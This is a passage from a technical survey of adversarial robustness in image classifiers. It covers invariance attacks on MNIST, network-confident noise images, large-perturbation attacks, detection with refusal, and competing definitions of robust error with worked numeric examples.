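The last column shows the fairer test, which limits the perturbation to 0.3α. This keeps it at 30% of the contrast between strokes and background, as in the standard test. At α = 0.7, a perturbation of 0.3 is 43% of the contrast, slightly more than the relative size at which people using a pixel editor changed the labels of most MNIST digits. Most of the jump at α = 0.9 and β = 0 disappears under the stricter limit, but the attack on the last row still succeeds almost every time.

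The result is easier to explain on the usual scale from 0 to 1, where that row's formula becomes x′ = 0.7x + 0.3. White strokes stay at 1 and the black background rises to 0.3. No pixel moves by more than 0.3, so the shifted digit is still inside the norm ball of the original. Adversarial training rewards a correct answer at such points, but not at points 0.21 further out.

The toy classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 would fail in the same way. A background of 0.3 still rounds to 0, so it classifies the shifted digit correctly, but an attacker needs to add only slightly more than 0.2 to make any background pixel round to 1. The real network was more fragile, because it also failed at settings where rounding would have protected it.

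Whether the shifted digits count as "near" depends on the norm. If 600 of the 784 pixels are background, raising them all by 0.3 is an l2 change of 0.3 × √600, or about 7.3. That is more than twice the distance between the 4 and the 9 in Goodfellow's closest l2 pair, although the l-infinity change is within the standard limit.

To measure how far an image is from the training set, Zhang and colleagues did not compare pixels. They compared the values that a network computes in one of its later layers, written h(x), and averaged the distances to the five nearest training images:

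distance(x) = (1/5) × [ ‖h(x) − h(x₁)‖₂ + … + ‖h(x) − h(x₅)‖₂ ]

Attacks on unaltered test images succeeded more often when the images were farther from the training data, and the trend was clear on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are already in blind spots.

By the same measure, however, the shifted digits' distances from the training set were so similar to those of the original digits that the researchers could not reliably tell the two groups apart. Perhaps the network's later layers discard brightness, which would also explain why accuracy stays the same. If so, the experiment doesn't show that distance from the training data causes the weakness, though it does show that robustness within 0.3 of ordinary digits doesn't carry over to the same digits on a grey background.

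Whether those digits are rare or impossible depends on the choice of D. MNIST has black backgrounds, so the process that created it would practically never produce such digits, but a collection of scans on different kinds of paper might include them. People can read the digits in both cases, so the right answer is clear and the failure is a real mistake.

The effect was smaller on Fashion-MNIST. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, attack success at a limit of 0.1 rose from 6.40% to 62.60%, while accuracy stayed at about 86%. Zhang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in two defences with mathematical guarantees, which researchers can optimise only on the training images. Training on more varied brightness would probably remove this blind spot, but Zhang and colleagues argue that high-dimensional data can vary in too many ways for such training to cover them all.

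### Images that only a network would call a cat

A network can also be confident about images that have no class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of being a cat. To sample this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9.

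They then measure how the samples spread out. For each of D perpendicular directions (here D is the number of colour values), let λ be the variance of the samples along that direction. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If all the variance lies along one direction, PR is 1. If it is equal in every direction, PR is D, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

Samples from an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy look like static. Their PR was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A different estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network's samples and about 20 for photographs.

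The result also holds for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 with a caption such as "an image of a cat". Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that scored at least 0.6. The samples had a PR above 135,000 in an image space of 150,528 dimensions. A caption of random letters gave the same result as "a photo of a bedroom", even though no correct image exists for random letters.

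The researchers propose that this spread explains ordinary adversarial examples. If the images that a network calls cats reach into nearly every part of the space, every photograph of a dog has such an image nearby. Their supporting toy model treats the "cat" region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. They estimate that the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 when the ellipsoid fills all 3,072 dimensions. That is still a distance of about 7, while an attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by only 1.7 in the l2 norm. The toy model therefore explains the direction of the effect but not most of its size.

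The theory predicts that robust networks have a lower PR and regions further from random points. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The most robust had a PR of about 250, still far above that of photographs. The squared distance from random noise to the region approached zero for the networks with the highest PR and reached about 600 for those with the lowest.

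Some samples from the most robust networks were recognisable. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, and its PR for those classes was 140, 133 and 80 respectively. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable, and its PR ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across classes.

### Is 3,060 against 10 a fair comparison?

The comparison is uneven because the network's samples start as noise, while the human side uses photographs. Uniform noise has nearly equal variance in every direction, so its PR is close to 3,072. If the network classifies the samples as "cat" after only a small adjustment, they remain mostly noise and their PR stays high. The two predictions are less independent than they look because a network that requires a larger adjustment will usually have both a greater distance and a lower PR.

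If the search had instead started from photographs of cats to which the network already gives a probability above 0.9, it would have stopped immediately, and the same region of the same network would have had a PR of about 10. The researchers did repeat the distance measurements starting from photographs, and the distances were only slightly shorter than from noise. That supports their claim about distance but doesn't make the comparison of dimensions fairer.

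People also accept far more images as cats than cameras produce. A cat with faint noise is still a cat, whichever pixels the noise changes, so the set of images that people call cats extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions and, strictly speaking, has dimension 3,072. The same is true of the sets for ordinary networks and for the most robust network, because the probability changes smoothly and every image comfortably above 0.9 is surrounded by others above 0.9.

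However, adding faint noise to photographs would hardly change their PR. In the 2026 study of large perturbations, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, five people recognised 81% of CIFAR-10 images with random noise of l2 size 2.5, against 85% of clean ones. If cat photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 in each colour value, their total variance is 3,072 × 0.25², or 192. If that variance is spread equally over 10 directions, their PR is 10. The noise adds only 2.5², or 6.25, to the variance, which raises PR to about 10.7. The human set has full dimension but is very thin in most directions, and those directions have little effect on PR because it is weighted by variance.

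The figures of 3,060 and 10 therefore measure how particular samples are spread, not the dimensions of two sets of accepted images. The more direct finding is that an ordinary network can classify noise as a cat with high confidence after a small adjustment that leaves the image looking like noise.

An earlier study also casts doubt on the link between dimension and fragility. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated dimension by searching random flat slices of image space. A flat slice and a flat region are likely to meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space. In a room, for example, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. The smallest slice in which a search reliably finds a "cat" therefore indicates the dimension of the cat region. For every CIFAR-10 class, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions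 were enough, which puts each class's estimated dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072.

In that study, a higher dimension went with better accuracy and more robustness to random noise and other common image damage, so a high dimension is evidently not always a sign of a worse model. Salvatore and colleagues found the opposite relation with adversarial robustness, but the results may be compatible because the studies used different measures and different kinds of robustness. Fort and colleagues also found an exception in their own data: averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. Adversarial training might also cause both the lower PR and the higher robust accuracy by making the network less responsive to faint patterns, without either causing the other.

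No class is right for the images of static, so a classifier that must choose among ten classes will mislabel all of them. It fails by reporting a probability above 0.9 instead of spreading the probability over the classes or giving no answer.

### Large changes that leave the prediction alone

An attacker can also begin with a real image and destroy it without changing the model's prediction. Ali Borji proposed this attack in the 2022 version of *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. The ideal result resembles an invariance adversarial example, but with a large change that may leave no class at all. To avoid consulting people, the attack only requires a minimum distance:

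‖x′ − x‖ > ε_min and f(x′) = y

A model can fail in the opposite way from the usual attack, by keeping its prediction when a person's judgment would change. Borji gives the example of approaching a green traffic light in heavy rain. A driver who can no longer make out the light would slow down, but a self-driving car that stayed confident of "green" might not.

Requiring a minimum distance from the original image doesn't guarantee that the class has gone, since a 4 shifted sideways by a few pixels can meet the requirement and still be a 4. The 2022 paper assumed, without testing this, that people would fail on its most distorted images. The 2026 paper tested it on CIFAR-10 with five people, who could answer "cannot tell". The network kept the original label with a confidence of about 1 throughout.

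| l2 size of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, designed changes | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People's accuracy, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

These figures are rough, since the 8% at size 16 is one correct answer in twelve. But the fall from 85% is much too large to be due to chance in a small sample, and at the two largest sizes people chose "cannot tell" about 80% of the time. Random noise of the same size was about as damaging, so people fail because of the amount of change rather than its design. The design keeps the network confident. A separately trained network still gave the original label to 48.5% of the images at size 16, against 14.5% with random noise, so the design also left something that another network could use.

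Adversarial training did not help. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks still predicted the original label for all the heavily distorted images, just as the undefended network did. These unchanged predictions would count as successes under robust error if the perturbation limit were large enough to include the images.

A related idea is the metamer. *MAME* (2026) defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. The system can be a person or a model, and *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to artificial networks. If a network gives a photograph and a heavily distorted version the same label, the two are not necessarily full metamers, because the network's internal values for them may differ.

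Those internal values could help an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the training data. Borji set several detectors to flag 5% of clean images. Two that relied on the network's outputs flagged none of the distorted images, because the network was as confident about them as about real photographs. A detector that measured how far an image's internal values were from those of clean images flagged every distorted image.

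That protection worked only if the attacker did not know about the detector. When the attacker also tried to keep the internal values ordinary, detection fell from 100% to 0%, while at least 99% of the images kept their label. A second detector that the attacker had not used was just as ineffective. The protection also depended on the type of network. For a vision transformer, the same kind of detector caught only 43% to 50% of the distorted images, even without an attempt to evade it.

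Calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, looked perfect on the distorted images because the calculation counts the original label as correct. If the right answer is "no class", the model is almost always wrong despite being almost certain.

### Attacks without a norm limit

Large perturbations are a fairer test of classification when people can still name the class. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image that clearly shows either a bird or a bicycle, whether or not it is close to a known image. A model may answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it fails if it makes one confident mistake.

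A panel of people decides the correct label, and an attack can succeed only if they unanimously agree that the image is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. This rule excludes static and images whose class the attack has blurred. It prevents disputes over images with no clear class, but leaves the model untested on them. A successful attack proves that the model can make an unambiguous mistake, but not how often it does.

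Relying on human judges also limits how many attacks can be evaluated. Brown and colleagues proposed allowing each team at most ten attacks a day and awarding half of the prize money to the first model that survived 90 days. They planned a warm-up with fixed attacks before the main contest, and in May 2024 the project page still described the warm-up as under way. One network on the leaderboard scored from 2.5% to 98.8% across the tests, even though it could decline to answer 20% of the time.

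Attackers can change an image in many ways when there is no norm limit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) lists attacks that sharpen edges, change textures and colours, or imitate motion blur. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used an image generator with separate controls for style and fine detail, and adjusted these controls until a classifier made a mistake. Changes to fine detail are barely noticeable, but changes to style can alter colours and poses or add and remove objects.

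They report that the results look natural to people and get past certified defences. The defences' proofs still hold, because they cover only the norm ball. However, a natural-looking image can belong to a different class from the original. If the generator removes the object that the label refers to, the classifier may be right to change its prediction. People therefore have to confirm the image's class as well as its realism.

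### Can a model refuse to answer?

A model should refuse to classify an image that has no class. Refusing a readable digit on a grey background avoids a mistake, but a better model would classify it. Refusing an ordinary photograph is a failure. A model that refused everything would never make a confident mistake, so *Learning to Verify* (2026) considers both the quality of the answers and the share of inputs the model answers. Brown and colleagues let models refuse any attack image but at most 20% of a set of clean images.

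Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the option to refuse gives a model a limited advantage, even though refusing only requires detecting that something is wrong. The paper defines a detector as a classifier that may also refuse. A detector is robust on an image x at a limit ε if it gives x the correct label y and either gives y or refuses on every perturbed image within ε of x. Anyone with such a detector can use it to build an ordinary classifier, with no option to refuse, that is robust at ε/2.

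Given an image x̂, the classifier first runs the detector and returns the detector's answer if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's answer for that image.

Suppose that x̂ is a perturbed version of x, at most ε/2 away. The search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within reach and the detector accepts it. Any other image x″ that the search finds satisfies

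d(x, x″) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x″) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust within ε of x, so its answer on x″ must be y. The new classifier is therefore correct.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can serve as a detector at ε if it refuses any input that has an image within ε/2 that it would classify differently. The midpoint between x and any perturbed image within ε of x is at most ε/2 from each. The classifier gives this midpoint the label y, so the detector cannot accept the perturbed image with any other label. The drawback is that the detector also refuses clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

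Several conditions limit what the theorem says about refusal:

- The search may be far too slow to run, so the theorem does not turn a detector into a practical classifier. It does preserve the amount of training data required.
- The distance must obey the triangle inequality, which the proof uses in the formula above. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, its number of adjacent altered pixels, does not.
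- Refusing a clean image counts as an error. Otherwise a detector could refuse everything.
- The theorem covers only inputs within ε of natural data. It does not rule out an easy way to detect static that is far from every photograph.

Robustness with refusal still scores answers against the label inherited from the original input. If a perturbation turns an image of a horse into one of a dog, the detector can refuse without penalty, which reduces the pressure to answer "horse". But the correct answer, "dog", still counts as an error.

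Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built. For instance, one detector's claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an l2 limit of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Such a classifier might exist, since the search could use unlimited computing time, but Tramèr found no evidence that extra computing time at this stage makes models robust. A more likely explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them.

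Certified results fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, twice that limit.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a more recent detector against an attack designed to evade it. The paper reports that adding the detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08%. With a much weaker classifier, robust accuracy rose from 6.84% to 77.44%, so the detector provided almost all of the protection. These scores count an attacked image as a success for the defense if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. Comparing them with Tramèr's theorem would also require subtracting the clean images that the detector rejects.

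Those refusals can be numerous. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) measured how their number grows with the size of the attacks a detector has to cover. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, one detector caught at least 99% of attacks at every size limit tested, but it refused 4.0% of clean images at a limit of 0.05, 20.0% at 0.3 and 32.2% at 0.5. The last rate would have exceeded the 20% allowed in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

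## How do rival definitions of robustness judge the same classifier?

A classifier that gives the true class of every possible input can still have a high robust error, because a change of answer inside the norm ball counts as a mistake even when the true class has changed too. Using another definition of robustness can reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

### What should the prediction match?

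*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the existing definitions by what each compares with f(x′), the prediction on the perturbed input. In the formulas below, x is a random draw from the data distribution D, x′ is any input within ε of x, and O is the labelling oracle.

Prediction change: Pr[ f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ ]

Corrupted instance: Pr[ f(x′) ≠ O(x) for some x′ ]

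Error region: Pr[ f(x′) ≠ O(x′) for some x′ ]

The prediction-change error is the share of inputs on which a perturbation can change the classifier's answer. It doesn't depend on the true labels, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" has an error of zero by this measure.

The corrupted-instance error is the robust error that leaderboards use, and it judges predictions against the inherited label O(x). The name suits the task of recovering an original's label from a damaged copy, where the inherited label is correct by definition. For example, a bank reading a smudged cheque wants the 4 that the customer wrote, even if anyone would now read it as a 9.

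The error-region error is the share of inputs that have a point within the limit whose predicted class differs from that point's own true class. A perfect classifier has no such points, so its error is zero at any limit. Diochnos and colleagues recommend this definition as the default and say the other two could serve as approximations when O(x′), the true class of the perturbed point, is unavailable.

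Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball". They prefer the exact version but acknowledge that computing it requires true labels for inputs outside the training set, whereas the constant version needs only the label of x. The exact version is much less studied, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes, and the need for these extra labels may be why. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still sets out all three definitions, while *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the inherited label, as is customary.

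If the classifier is right about every natural input, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions give the same error. If the true class also stays constant within the perturbation limit, the error-region definition gives that same error too.

### One example, opposite rankings

Suppose every input is a number between 0 and 1. Half of the data belong to class A and are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The other half belong to class B and are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. The oracle assigns every input below 0.45 to A and every input above 0.45 to B. The attacker can move an input by up to 0.1.

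A classifier with its threshold at 0.45 agrees with the oracle everywhere, but the attacker can still change its answer on inputs between 0.35 and 0.4 by pushing them past 0.45. Each class spreads half of the data over a length of 0.4, a density of 1.25, so the classifier's prediction-change error, the share of the data in that range, is 0.05 × 1.25, or 6.25%.

A classifier with its threshold at 0.52 is wrong between 0.45 and 0.52, where it predicts A and the oracle's label is B. The attacker can change the classifier's prediction only for inputs between 0.6 and 0.62, which make up 2.5% of the data. But the attacker can move inputs into the misclassified region from both sides, starting between 0.35 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.62, so the error-region error is 8.75%.

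| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.45 (the oracle's) | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.25% |
| Threshold 0.52 | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 8.75% |
| Always answers A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 56.25% |

By robust error, the oracle's own rule is the worst of the three thresholds. By error region, it is the best.

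The MNIST network with a proven accuracy of 87% at a perturbation limit of 0.4 shows a similar gap on real images. Its corrupted-instance error is at most 13%. If the proof also covers 87% of the digits that people edited by hand, the network's error-region error on those digits is at least 75%, measured against human labels.

The definitions can also give different results when natural data cover every possible input. Diochnos and colleagues studied strings of random bits, with rules that output "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks ten bits, while the classifier checks those ten and ninety others. The classifier is wrong on only about one random string in 1,024, because the true answer is almost always "no". To change the classifier's output to "yes", an attacker has to turn every 0 among its hundred bits into a 1, which takes about 50 changes on average. To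 cause a mistake, the attacker only has to change the 0s among the ten bits in the true rule, which takes about five. The true answer then becomes "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no", as in an invariance adversarial example. The prediction-change definition therefore overstates the number of changes needed to cause a mistake by a factor of about ten.

### Why natural data cannot decide

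A large enough random sample would expose the faulty bit rule, but not the wrong threshold on the line from 0 to 1. No data falls between 0.45 and 0.52, where the thresholds disagree, so all three score 100% on every natural test set. Exposing the wrong threshold requires asking the oracle about a point in that gap, such as 0.48.

The oracle might also assign no class to any point in the gap between 0.4 and 0.6. Every threshold would then be wrong there, and the attacker could move 25% of the data into the gap. Only a classifier that could abstain would avoid these errors.

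Gourdeau and colleagues prove that sometimes no amount of data or computing power can overcome this kind of ignorance. Suppose the true class is either the first bit of a string or the second, and the two bits are always equal in the data. Every labelled example then fits both rules. An attacker who flips the first bit produces a string on which the rules disagree, so any answer is wrong under one of them. The classifier's error rates under the two rules, measured by the error-region definition, therefore add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

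If each perturbed input inherits the original input's label, the error becomes computable here, but a constant classifier scores better than the true rule. When the first bit is the true class, flipping it always changes the correct answer. The true rule changes its answer too, so it no longer matches the inherited label and has a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always answers 0 has a robust error of 50% if the two classes are equally common.

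After ordinary training, a network's behaviour away from the data can depend on chance. Suggala and colleagues consider data that vary in only a few of many dimensions and are always zero in the rest. A linear classifier has a weight for every dimension, but training on these data doesn't change the weights for the empty dimensions, so they keep their random starting values. The resulting classifier is as accurate as possible on natural data, but an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of inputs by making small changes in the empty dimensions. The more empty dimensions there are, the smaller these changes need to be. Here the researchers know which classifier is right because they chose the true rule themselves.

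### Requiring the label to stay the same

An obvious repair is to count only perturbations that leave the true class alone, as Wang and colleagues did in 2016. Suggala and colleagues turned the condition into a measure of error. A perturbation from x to x′ counts against a classifier only if

f(x) = O(x), O(x′) = O(x) and f(x′) ≠ O(x)

On the line, the perfect classifier, with its threshold at 0.45, now has an error of 0% and is no longer penalised, while the threshold at 0.52 has an error of 2.5%. But the threshold at 0.5 also has an error of 0%, although it misclassifies the point 0.48, which an attacker can reach from class A. The condition excludes this mistake because the perturbation changes the true class. It excludes every invariance adversarial example for the same reason, including the certified network's mistakes on handmade digits. The revised definition therefore no longer counts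 correct changes of label as excessive sensitivity, but it still doesn't measure excessive invariance.

It also requires the oracle's label for every perturbed image that an attack considers. Suggala and colleagues suggest that another well-trained model could replace the oracle. That would be risky for photographs, because robust networks and people often disagree.

In theoretical work, it is easy to guarantee that a perturbation preserves the true label, because the author chooses the true rule. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) makes the correct output depend on one direction in the input space and lets the attacker move only at right angles to it. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) does something similar and relates its result to ordinary robust error, which is an upper bound on the share of inputs open to a label-preserving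 attack. The bound can be loose. For the oracle's own threshold, it is 6.25%, but the true share is zero.

### Letting the limit vary

Another group of revised definitions still gives a perturbed input the label of the original, but lets the perturbation limit vary by input. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, motivate this with four points in a plane. Two points of opposite classes on the left are 0.2 apart, and two on the right are 1.1 apart. A single limit above 0.1 would assign both labels to some inputs between the left pair. With a limit of 0.1, a boundary may pass as close as 0.1 to a point on the right, even though it could stay 0.55 away from both.

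Their adaptive loss uses the Bayes optimal classifier, which returns the most probable class. Around each input, they draw the largest ball in which the Bayes classifier's output is constant, and the classifier under test must give the correct label throughout that ball. The most probable class is undefined where there is no data, so they assign each point there to the nearer class. On the line, this puts the boundary at 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6. The threshold at 0.45 fails on every input of class A because its output changes 0.05 before the boundary. The threshold at 0.52 fails on every input of class B. Both have an error of 50%, and only the threshold at 0.5 has no error.

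Since nobody knows the Bayes optimal classifier for real data, they also define a version for a labelled sample. The limit for each example is

r(x) = c × (distance from x to the nearest example with a different label)

If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels never overlap, so no point inherits conflicting labels. With a large sample and c equal to 1/2, the threshold at 0.45 has an error of 12.5% on the line, and the one at 0.52 has an error of 5%.

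Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, reach the same boundary. Their neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier returns the most probable class on the data and, everywhere else, the class it assigns to the nearest natural input. They require a classifier's answer to stay constant around each input x, at all points closer to x than to any natural input of the other class. They prove that their classifier meets this requirement without losing accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can meet it over a strictly larger region around every input.

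Their ideal is also learnable. A nearest-neighbour classifier approaches it as the sample size n grows, if the number of neighbours it uses grows faster than log n.

Both proposals handle the gap with a convention about distance, and neither uses the oracle's boundary at 0.45. The convention would be harmless if distance tracked human judgement, but pixel norms often do not. With c at 1/2, even Goodfellow's closest l-infinity pair of MNIST digits would get an adaptive limit of 0.38, just below the limit at which people with a pixel editor changed the label of most digits. Measuring distances between real examples can therefore produce a limit that is larger than the standard one and no safer. A smaller c would help, but choosing its value would require asking people to judge the labels.

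### Safe and unsafe directions

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* combines a label condition with a varying limit. It defines an adversarial perturbation as one that stays in the input domain, keeps the true label and causes a misclassification. To apply this to real images, Muthukumar and colleagues call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class, and then measure how far a perturbation δ goes in such directions:

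threat(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) ]

Here u is a unit vector, ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ covers along u, and g(x, u) is the distance from x to the class boundary along u. If g is exact, a perturbation that changes the true class always has a threat above 1.

Computing g exactly requires knowing all the class boundaries, so the researchers approximate it from training images. They choose 50 representatives of each ImageNet class, treat the direction from x to each representative of another class as unsafe, and set g to half the distance to that representative.

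Suppose an attacker moves an input on the line from 0.38 to 0.47, which changes its class from A to B. The exact threat is 0.09/0.07, or about 1.29. If the nearest representative of class B is at 0.6, the approximate threat is only 0.09/0.11, or about 0.82, and the perturbation counts as safe because the approximation again places the boundary near the middle of the gap.

| Definition | Information needed | Error at 0.45 | Error at 0.5 | Error at 0.52 |
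|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggala and colleagues, limit 0.1 | True class of every perturbed input | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Chowdhury and Urner, exact | Most probable class wherever data occur, and a distance | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Chowdhury and Urner, from a large sample | Labelled examples, a distance and c (here 1/2) | 12.5% | 0% | 5% |
| Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri | Where each class occurs, and a distance | 12.5% | 0% | 5% |
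| Exact threat up to 1, limit 0.1 | Distance to the true class boundary in every direction | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Approximate threat up to 1, limit 0.1 | Labelled representatives and a scaling factor (here 1/2) | 6.25% | 0% | 2.5% |

The approximation did better on a coarser task. The researchers applied 30 kinds of common damage, such as blur, noise and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The approximation assigned a low threat to most kinds of damage and a high threat to replacing a photograph with one from another class. No l-infinity limit could separate the two groups. But the researchers assumed that the damage preserved the label, and a swap for a different photograph is the easiest change of class to recognise. The experiment doesn't show whether the approximation would assign a high threat to a slight change that turns a horse into a dog.

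They also tested six robust ImageNet networks at an l-infinity limit of 16/255, with and without a restriction on threat. Under the restriction, the best network's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. Another network's rose from 4% to 17%, and it moved from sixth place to fifth. We can conclude little from a rise alone, because restricting the attacker cannot lower robust accuracy. The researchers also searched for perturbations without the threat restriction and then adjusted them to meet it, so an attack designed for the restriction might find more failures.

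### The case for keeping norm balls

Every definition of robustness that follows the true label more closely than a norm ball does requires information that is hard to get or unavailable. A norm ball requires only a radius and a distance formula. Anyone can check whether a perturbation is within 8/255 and whether the network's prediction on the perturbed image matches the dataset label, so two laboratories can compare results without first agreeing on what a blurry image shows. The ball's simple shape also makes mathematical proofs about it possible.

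Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, list six quantities that researchers use to describe robustness within a norm ball and find no agreement on which one represents it, so even these results are not fully comparable. Some quantities record whether an attack succeeded or a proof exists, and others record whether the misclassified share of the ball is below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, the threshold at 0.52 passes on every input from the line, while the perfect threshold fails on 3.75% of them. Changing the tolerance changes the size of the errors, but the wrong classifier still scores better under the inherited label.

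The definitions agree when the perturbation limit is small enough. If the attacker on the line can move inputs by at most 0.05, no natural input can reach the oracle's boundary, so prediction change, corrupted instance and error region all give the same result, and any failure is a real mistake under all three. Robustness in a small norm ball is therefore necessary for robustness in any broader sense, which makes norm balls a good way to refute an exaggerated claim. They are weaker evidence in support of a claim, because at 0.05 all three thresholds have zero error and the stretch on which they disagree remains untested.

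Norm-ball training can also preserve ordinary accuracy at larger limits. Suggala and colleagues prove that it preserves the best possible accuracy if some Bayes optimal rule gives the same answer everywhere within the limit around each natural input. On the line, with a limit of 0.1, the rule with a threshold of 0.5 meets that condition. Training would then produce a classifier that is right about all natural data but wrong between 0.45 and 0.5.

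### Starting from what an attacker can do

A norm ball may be a convenient scientific test without describing any real threat. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on security should begin with an actual attacker and ask which inputs that person could supply. They distinguish five sets of rules:

- The attacker receives a natural input and may change it only in ways that nobody could notice.
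- The attacker receives a natural input and may change it visibly, but has to preserve its content. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, as long as viewers can follow the fight.
- The attacker may supply anything that looks unsuspicious, such as a disguised face that a guard would accept.
- The attacker may supply anything that carries a certain content, as a spammer does with an advertisement.
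- The attacker may supply anything at all, for instance to unlock a stolen phone.

Norm-ball tests most closely match the case where changes are unnoticeable, but the researchers could not find a compelling real example of that case. The usual example in the literature is a stop sign with a subtle pattern that misleads a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works.

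They tested the rule about preserving content on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Their attack could change background pixels by any amount but left the digit and its immediate surroundings untouched. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits remained readable. These changes are so large that a norm ball containing them would also contain digits of other classes. A simpler attack drew a random line across the digit and needed a median of only six attempts to cause an error.

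If a classifier gets some natural inputs wrong, an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until one is misclassified. This is called a test set attack. People have used objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone to fool a phone app that recognises hot dogs. Many defences against small perturbations increase the error rate on unaltered images, which makes this attack easier.

Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much weight ordinary test errors deserve. Attackers care whether an error is easy to find and repeat, and even a tiny set of inputs can contain such errors. He would weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often one is likely to appear. In one comparison, a defended network was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defends studying small perturbations as basic research.

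Starting from the attacker still requires true labels, but it sometimes makes them easier to obtain. Wang and colleagues describe a study of malicious PDF files in which the oracle was a virtual machine that opened each altered file and recorded whether it still did harm. The error-region definition is practical there, because a computer can determine O(x′). For spam or a disguised face, people have to judge whether the change preserved the content.

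### What a low error justifies

A low error supports a different claim under each definition, and researchers can avoid much of the confusion by making only that claim.

| Definition | What a low error shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | The answer is stable near natural inputs | Whether the answer is right |
| Corrupted instance | The classifier usually recovers the original label from a perturbed copy | Whether that label still describes the copy |
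| Error region | The classifier is usually right about everything within the limit | Behaviour beyond the limit |
| Label-preserving perturbations only | The classifier rarely changes its answer when the class stays the same | Whether it changes its answer when the class does |
| Nearest natural class | The classifier extends labels from the data according to the chosen distance | Whether people would extend them in the same way |
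| A specified attacker | The classifier withstands the actions tested | Attackers with other options |

These claims also depend on how researchers obtained the figure, especially under the error-region definition. If a panel labels only the images found by searching for changed predictions, it can show that a classifier makes mistakes, but not that its error under this definition is low.

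## Must an accurate classifier be vulnerable?

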